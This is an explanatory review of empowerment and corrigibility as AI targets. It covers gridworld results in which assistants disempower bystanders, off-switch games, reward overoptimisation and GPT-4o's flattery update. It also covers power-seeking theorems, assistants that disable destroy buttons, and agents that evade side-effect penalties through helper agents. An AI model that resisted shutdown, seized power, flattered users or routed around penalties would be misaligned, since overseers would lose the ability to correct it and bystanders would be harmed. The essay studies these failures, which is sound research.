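The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if *D* is above zero. The user and the bystander follow the same rules in both cases, so any difference comes from the assistant.

Their theorem concerns actions that increase the user's present and future empowerment while reducing the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes these actions sufficiently more often than the reference assistant, and gains elsewhere don't make up for the losses, the bystander ends up disempowered. For example, if it takes the equivalent of ten extra actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, the loss is at least 2 bits minus any gains. The theorem does little more than add up losses and gains, but it makes clear that the harm depends on what the assistant habitually chooses. Being able to block a corridor does the bystander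 no harm if the assistant leaves it open.

### The gridworld experiments

Yang and colleagues built a test suite called Disempower-Grid. Each world is a 5-by-5 grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The simulated user and bystander each plan a route to their own goal and get a new goal when they reach it. The reference assistant acts at random.

The experiments covered 400 generated layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. One version of the assistant maximises the user's empowerment. The other pursues the user's goal; the paper calls this goal inference, though its technical description gives the assistant access to the goal. The table shows how often each version disempowered the bystander:

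| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates run from 27% to 96%. The choice of target made no significant difference for the two weaker assistants but a large one for the two stronger ones. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, perhaps because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help without getting in the bystander's way.

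A plausible explanation for the freezing result is that the bystander gets in the way of an assistant pursuing the user's goal, and freezing prevents this. An assistant pursuing the user's empowerment has less reason to interfere, because the empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random. In other layouts, an assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, or narrowed a passage with boxes and stood in the gap. In one, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box.

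Whether that last case counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline, as with the penalties for side effects. A random assistant sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment. It would not if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing. The method of estimating empowerment also departs from the definition, because it tries each possible first action and then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the rest of the three steps. The estimate therefore reflects the position the assistant has left the bystander in, but largely leaves out how the trained assistant would respond to what the bystander does next.

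Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They generated 110 layouts in which people needed a key to enter their goal. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander. Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander collected more reward and the user less. Weighting the two people equally was also a choice, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

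Gridworlds can show that an assistant may harm bystanders without malice, and they let researchers change the assistant's target while keeping everything else fixed. But the results don't tell us how common this harm is elsewhere. The generator deliberately starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap them, and the percentages count layouts rather than measure how much each bystander lost. Simulated bystanders also don't complain, negotiate or ask the user to call the assistant off. Real bystanders do, but only if they can tell that an assistant is causing their problem, such as never being able to get a meeting room.

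### Ways of protecting the other person

Take a manager whose assistant books scarce meeting rooms. The manager can currently choose from two slots and a colleague from four. The assistant could follow any of three policies:

| Policy | Manager's slots | Colleague's slots | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book freely | 64 | 1 | 6 |
| Leave the colleague a choice | 16 | 2 | 5 |
| Leave the colleague's slots alone | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |

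Adding up both people's bits favours booking freely, which leaves the colleague no choice. A **threshold** of two slots each, similar to Nussbaum's, rules that out and allows the second policy. But thresholds don't settle how to divide what lies above them, or whom to help first when there isn't enough for everyone to reach them.

The policy favoured by Heitzig and Potham's **inequality-averse sum** depends on ξ, which sets its aversion to inequality. If every slot is certain to be available, the assistant minimises the sum of 1/*n*^ξ over all people, where *n* is the number of slots a person has. At ξ = 1, the second policy scores 0.56 and the third 0.58, so the assistant takes two of the colleague's slots. At ξ = 2, the scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so it leaves the colleague's slots alone.

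Treating **rights as constraints** avoids that calculation. If the assistant may not remove anyone else's slots, it can choose only the third policy. But this rule protects whatever people happen to have. If the colleague had started with 64 slots and the manager with two, it would have protected that arrangement too.

**Bargaining** lets people trade what their rights protect. The colleague might give up two slots in return for first choice next month. *Lewd and Prude* (2009) offers the same way out of Sen's paradox, quoting a version in which the two men agree that Prude alone will read the book. Each waives a right, and both get an outcome they prefer. But after agreeing, Prude has a reason to skip the book and Lewd has a reason to read it in secret. Somebody would have to check what they read, which would be illiberal. Bargains also depend on how easily each side can refuse, and a colleague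 may not feel able to refuse a manager.

Constraints that people can waive seem the best starting point for a personal assistant, because identifying whose booking it is about to remove is usually easier than comparing two people's power. Thresholds are still needed for people who start with too little for a constraint to protect.

### Losing influence together

All these remedies deal with gains and losses to identifiable people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss that people could suffer together even while each gets what they ask for.

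They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought, which limits how far they can neglect people. If AI becomes the better alternative in almost every role, that dependence disappears and deliberate steering gets harder. A company that replaces its staff can undercut one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies can then spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to resist.

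Kulveit and colleagues think this process could leave people unable to secure even the resources they need to survive, without any AI seizing power or disobeying anyone. They conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

Measures of individual power can miss such a loss. In a referendum with a million voters where no single ballot would change the result, each voter has 0 bits of empowerment over the outcome. The electorate as a whole has 1 bit, since it can choose yes or no. If a government cancelled the referendum and decided for itself, the electorate would lose its bit. The sum of the individual scores would stay at zero, so an assistant that maximised that sum would have no reason to oppose the cancellation.

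Sharma and colleagues suggest how distorted judgement in individual conversations could contribute to the process. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but produce work that departs from their human members' values, a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody on the team holds.

### Would everyone lose?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose influence. He argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earn. AI may produce most culture, but people with money would still decide what sells. And the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, then coordinate to prevent it. Davidson finds the argument for gradual disempowerment convincing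 mainly where AI is misaligned or where a small group ends up with power. He guesses that either catastrophic misalignment or extreme concentration of power is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power to well-aligned AI.

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is a loss, since aligned AI might make better decisions than people do, giving them more effective control over their circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes depending on AI from being permanently disempowered, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. On that definition, a society that delegates nearly everything but could still reverse the decision has not lost its agency.

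Defenders of the argument answer that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain collects its taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend them. Shareholders and ministers could end up in the same position if AI systems serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge of it. Property and taxation also depend on a state willing to enforce them. The monarchy is an awkward example, though, because English kings lost much of their power openly, through civil war and revolution.

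Another reply to the worry is that future aligned AI will solve the problem. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit accepts that better thinking might help, but asks how people would get superhuman AI aligned with them in the first place. If companies and states build it under competitive pressure, that process will already have shaped whose interests the AI serves.

Even if Davidson is right about the small group, the argument still matters for agency-centred targets. A world in which a few hundred people keep their influence and eight billion lose theirs would be a failure whether we judge it by thresholds, inequality-averse sums or rights.

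More recent critics look at how people would respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People organise, strike, boycott and regulate, and they have redirected or reversed many technological trends. This is a good reason to doubt that people would slide smoothly into powerlessness, but not a reason to expect a good outcome. Jedlička thinks the anticipation of advanced AI may itself set off major social conflict.

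*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the remedies for non-economic disempowerment are political, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true at first, but Kulveit and colleagues claim that governments will have less and less reason to respond to those votes. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the tokens AI systems process, therefore calls for legislation before that incentive disappears. The tax could fund public services or an income for people who lose their jobs. It would also make the state more dependent on revenue from AI, so citizens would need some power over the government that doesn't depend on the taxes they pay.

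## What each target asks of a very capable AI

The remedies for conflicts between people assume that someone can still correct an assistant that goes wrong. A system much more capable than the people it serves might prevent that correction. It might also find unforeseen ways to score well on its target.

### The off-switch game

A robot pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown. As Russell says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about what a person wants can outweigh this reason. The robot in the paper serves a person's preferences but doesn't know whether a particular action would be good for that person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide.

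Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −3. The three choices are then worth:

- **Act:** ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −0.5
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Let the person decide:** ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad.

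This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +2, acting is worth 1.95 and deferring is worth 1.98. But if the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth only 1.78, so the robot acts without permission. With these numbers, it does so whenever it is more than about 93% sure. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. Whether the robot defers depends on how much it trusts its own judgement compared with the person's. A self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off mid-journey, but a very capable AI might have similar grounds for overruling adults.

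The original game also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from their decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself.

Even a perfectly rational person may not get to decide if the robot knows things they don't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a robot has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the robot knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

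| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The robot does better if it runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the robot could tell the person everything it had observed, it could always leave the decision to them. But Garber and colleagues found cases where limited communication, or giving the person more information, made the robot defer less. A robot that already knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

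Deference can also fail because of a programming error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. In the 5% of cases where the robot has this error and the risky action is bad, it takes that action and ignores any order to shut down. These cases alone lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the robot can ever gain.

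Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order raises the average to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid situations where people can give it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help, because it then shuts down even when it is working properly. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot in an assistance game will respond properly to shutdown requests. Two of these conditions are that the robot knows everything the person observes and that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily. So assistance games give a robot a reason to accept correction, but that reason is weakest when the robot is overconfident or its model is wrong, which is when people most need to be able to shut it down.

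### Optimising an incomplete target

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when an AI makes people worse off by optimising a target that includes most, but not all, of what they care about. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100.

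Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If its target contains only revenue and engagement, it raises those two at the expense of the others. The total first rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which reduces the total to 14.1.

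Here the loss is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit when, roughly, an ever larger amount of one good cannot make up for an ever greater lack of another, given limited resources. Then pursuing any fixed target that omits something will eventually push utility below any given level, as long as the omitted good can fall far enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete targets avoid this result.

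The theorem assumes that the system optimises without limit and that nobody corrects the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain if they keep updating the target, or if the target takes the whole state of the world into account. They regard the second result as support for penalising side effects. Uncertainty about the reward function is a weaker protection, because a robot in an assistance game makes the same mistake if every reward function it considers leaves out the well-being of the community.

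Reward models trained on people's comparisons are incomplete in this way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model to stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, its score from the large one rose at first and then fell, while its score from the smaller one kept rising. The problem was less severe when the imitating model was larger.

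A similar problem appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and withdrew it within days. The company believed that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. By noticing the fault and reversing it, people were in effect updating the target, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. That remedy works only if people can recognise the damage and are still able to stop it.

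### Why many goals call for power

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues studied what happens if a system has a goal nobody intended. They defined the power of a state as the average value an agent could achieve from it, over many possible reward functions *R*:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[*V*\*(*s*; *R*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the value of acting optimally. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The first factor turns the rest into an average per step. The resulting measure closely resembles goal-attainment power, but with ζ = 1 and an agent that makes no mistakes.

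Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the rewards of the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal for only a quarter of possible goals.

The theorems cover less tidy cases. Swapping the rewards of different states turns any reward function into new ones. If staying on offers at least a copy of every option that shutting down offers, at least as many of these reward functions favour staying on as favour shutting down. Under similar conditions, optimal policies tend to move towards states with more POWER.

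These theorems assume a finite world that the agent observes completely, rewards attached to states, and perfect planning. They also count every swapped version of a goal equally, though training does not pick goals at random. A later paper by Turner and Tadepalli drops the assumption of perfect planning and covers many ways of making decisions that designers could direct toward different goals. Both papers show that a system can have a reason to resist shutdown without valuing survival for its own sake. Neither proves that a trained AI will seek power or take it from people.

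### Should an AI maximise humanity's empowerment?

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) uses the same pattern to argue for empowerment as a target. Whatever people want in the long run, they are likely to need health, wealth, knowledge and influence to get it. An AI that gave them these things would therefore not need a detailed model of their values, which may change anyway. Cannell expects any advanced AI to need to estimate power in order to plan, and thinks designers could apply the same calculation to people instead of the AI. Any technical difficulty with this calculation would hamper a selfish AI just as much.

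Cannell accepts that an AI trying to empower people would probably start by acquiring resources for itself, which it could use to help them later. People could not tell it from a selfish AI by what it said or did, so they would have to examine its internal workings or test it in simulated worlds.

In reply, Steven Byrnes questioned whether an AI would learn a robust concept of empowerment. People understand the concept well enough in everyday cases, but Byrnes has no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He also questioned whether training could make an AI want to empower humanity, and asked to see the exact training signal. A person who feels bad about someone else's helplessness can help them, but can also stop thinking about them or stop caring. Cannell answered that the post made neither claim, because empowerment would be a built-in objective and not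 a concept the AI learned.

The third claim is that maximising humanity's empowerment would be good. Charlie Steiner had objected that an AI with this aim would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Byrnes agreed and added an example about changing people's values. An AI could gather resources on Monday and hand them over on Tuesday, or it could use Monday to brainwash someone into wanting more power, so that they gather more resources for the rest of their life. Byrnes could not see how the formula would score the first option higher.

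Cannell replied that a highly capable AI would produce wealth more effectively than a brainwashed person, and that learned human values could guide decisions about the near future. The first reply may be right about wealth, but it doesn't protect values that lead people to give up power, such as wanting to spend a year caring for a relative. Under the second, the AI would again need to learn what people want.

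Plans for many goals may begin the same way, but they diverge once people start using what they have gathered. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how much harm a small reward for a means can do. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 100, after which it takes about 100 steps to get another chance. Pursuing the goal repeatedly then earns about 1 per step. If the target also gives 5 for each step spent in the state just before the goal, the best policy under that target is to stay there and never reach the goal. If options matter only as means, an AI built to maximise them makes the same mistake.

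### Pausing, destroying and correcting

Heitzig and Potham examine whether an assistant that promotes goal-attainment power would let people switch it off. In their model, a person has *y* bits of power with the assistant's help and *x* bits without it. The assistant can enable a pause button, a destroy button, both or neither. Pressing the pause button removes the assistant's help for a while, and pressing the destroy button removes it for good. Each enabled button adds 1 bit of power because it gives the person another choice.

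They find that, for most settings, the assistant disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It disables both if its help is worth too much or if it expects the person to use the buttons too often. In their numerical example, help raises the person's power from 90 bits to 100, and the assistant allows pausing if the person's chance of pausing it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

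That figure rests on a slip in the proof, which raises the number of bits to a power, although the definition of long-term power uses the number of bits as an exponent. With the definition as given and ξ = η = 1, the assistant allows pausing only if that chance is below

1 / (γᵣ(2^(*y*−*x*) − 1)).

With γᵣ = 0.99, this is about 1 in 7 if the help is worth 3 bits and 1 in 1,000 if it is worth 10 bits. The assistant still usually disables the destroy button, but it allows pausing less often than Heitzig and Potham suggest. It tolerates interruption less as people depend on it more, and they may depend most on a very capable assistant.

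Heitzig and Potham also consider making the assistant assume a small chance that it will later turn into a system that minimises people's power. They suggest this partly to discourage dependence, but it might also give the assistant a reason to leave the destroy button working.

In the essay series *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), Max Harms distinguishes empowering people in general from empowering them to correct the AI. Harms's corrigible agent, meaning one open to correction, treats itself as a possibly flawed tool, and its only aim is to help the people in charge find and fix its flaws. An agent that promotes people's power overall may disable a button that destroys it, because people would be less powerful without the agent. A corrigible agent would keep the button working and explain what pressing it would do.

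Harms argues that corrigibility should be the agent's only target, because any further aim could give it a reason to resist correction. An agent that was only roughly corrigible might also help people notice the remaining errors. Cannell, by contrast, argues that corrigibility is useful only if the agent doesn't start with the right target. That is true, but designers can't be sure they have the right one. However, an agent built as Harms proposes would give bystanders no protection from the people in charge of it.

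### Acting through a second agent

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent only for changes in its own abilities. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong objected that an agent could therefore build a second agent that does the task by any means while keeping the first agent's abilities close to what they would have been if nothing had happened. The penalty would then stay small however powerful the second agent became.

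One reply is that building a powerful helper changes what the first agent could do, so the penalty applies at that moment. But it applies only once, and the agent can design the helper to keep the penalty low. Another reply is to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, which requires a way to identify helpers. Measuring what people can do would detect a helper that takes options away from them, but it requires a model of people.

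Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes AUP one of five objectives, in order of priority:

1. wait for a person's approval before acting
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid large or irreversible effects, as measured by a version of AUP
5. do the task well

The weights are far enough apart that doing the task better never justifies breaking one of the first four rules. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy is always to wait for approval. Unlike the original off-switch result, this doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty or the person's rationality, because waiting itself earns a reward. The agent must also give the same five objectives to any agent it creates, which addresses Armstrong's objection, provided designers can recognise every agent it creates. Nayebi also proves that no general test can decide whether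 an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has altered, will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. Its safety margins are possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, so that each round counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before. Even then, the bound on the chance of failure multiplies any error in the learned objectives by more than 400 million after ten rounds. The proof therefore gives little assurance about an agent that plans over weeks, although the ranking could still work well in practice.

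### Correction, errors and usefulness

The targets compare as follows:

| Target | Deference to correction | Damage from a slightly wrong specification | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference satisfaction | Lasts while the AI is unsure and trusts the person's judgement | Unlimited in the worst case, if the AI never considers what is missing | High, since help goes to what people want |
| Empowerment and goal-attainment power | Depends on how much power people would lose by switching the AI off | Useless options can displace useful ones | Broad, but the AI may oppose choices that use up options |
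| Capability thresholds | No formal result | Falls on whatever the list omits | High for people below a threshold, unclear above it |
| AUP | Discourages resistance if the AI plans far enough ahead | Limited, unless the AI can evade the penalty | Depends on a separate task, and a strong penalty can stop the AI finishing it |
| Nayebi's ranked objectives | Built in as the first priority | Bounded in theory, but the bound soon becomes too weak to help | Reduced by waiting for approval before every action |

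Deference is more secure as a separate rule than as a consequence of the target. An AI that defers because this serves people's preferences or their power will stop deferring when it calculates that acting alone would serve them better, and that calculation may contain the error that people need to correct. A separate rule can still fail if training doesn't instil it, but it doesn't depend on the AI having the right view of what is good for people.

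A slightly wrong specification does most damage when the AI maximises without limit. An AI that only had to bring people up to capability thresholds would have less reason to sacrifice everything else, since it would gain nothing by exceeding them. A penalty on side effects would also give the AI less reason to do so, as long as it covers effects on what people can do as well as on what the AI can do.

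Both kinds of caution make an AI less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its value to people, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. The loss is more obvious with Nayebi's agent, because someone has to approve each step. Requiring approval may be acceptable for a few irreversible decisions, but not for every line of code.

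Approval is also worth little if people can't judge what they are approving. Nayebi shows that an agent can be fully correctable and still do more harm than good. To prove that the ranked objectives benefit people, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer switches the agent off whenever, given what they know, they expect its plan to do more harm than shutdown would. If the agent can make plans that nobody else understands, the overseer may approve a harmful one even if they reason correctly.
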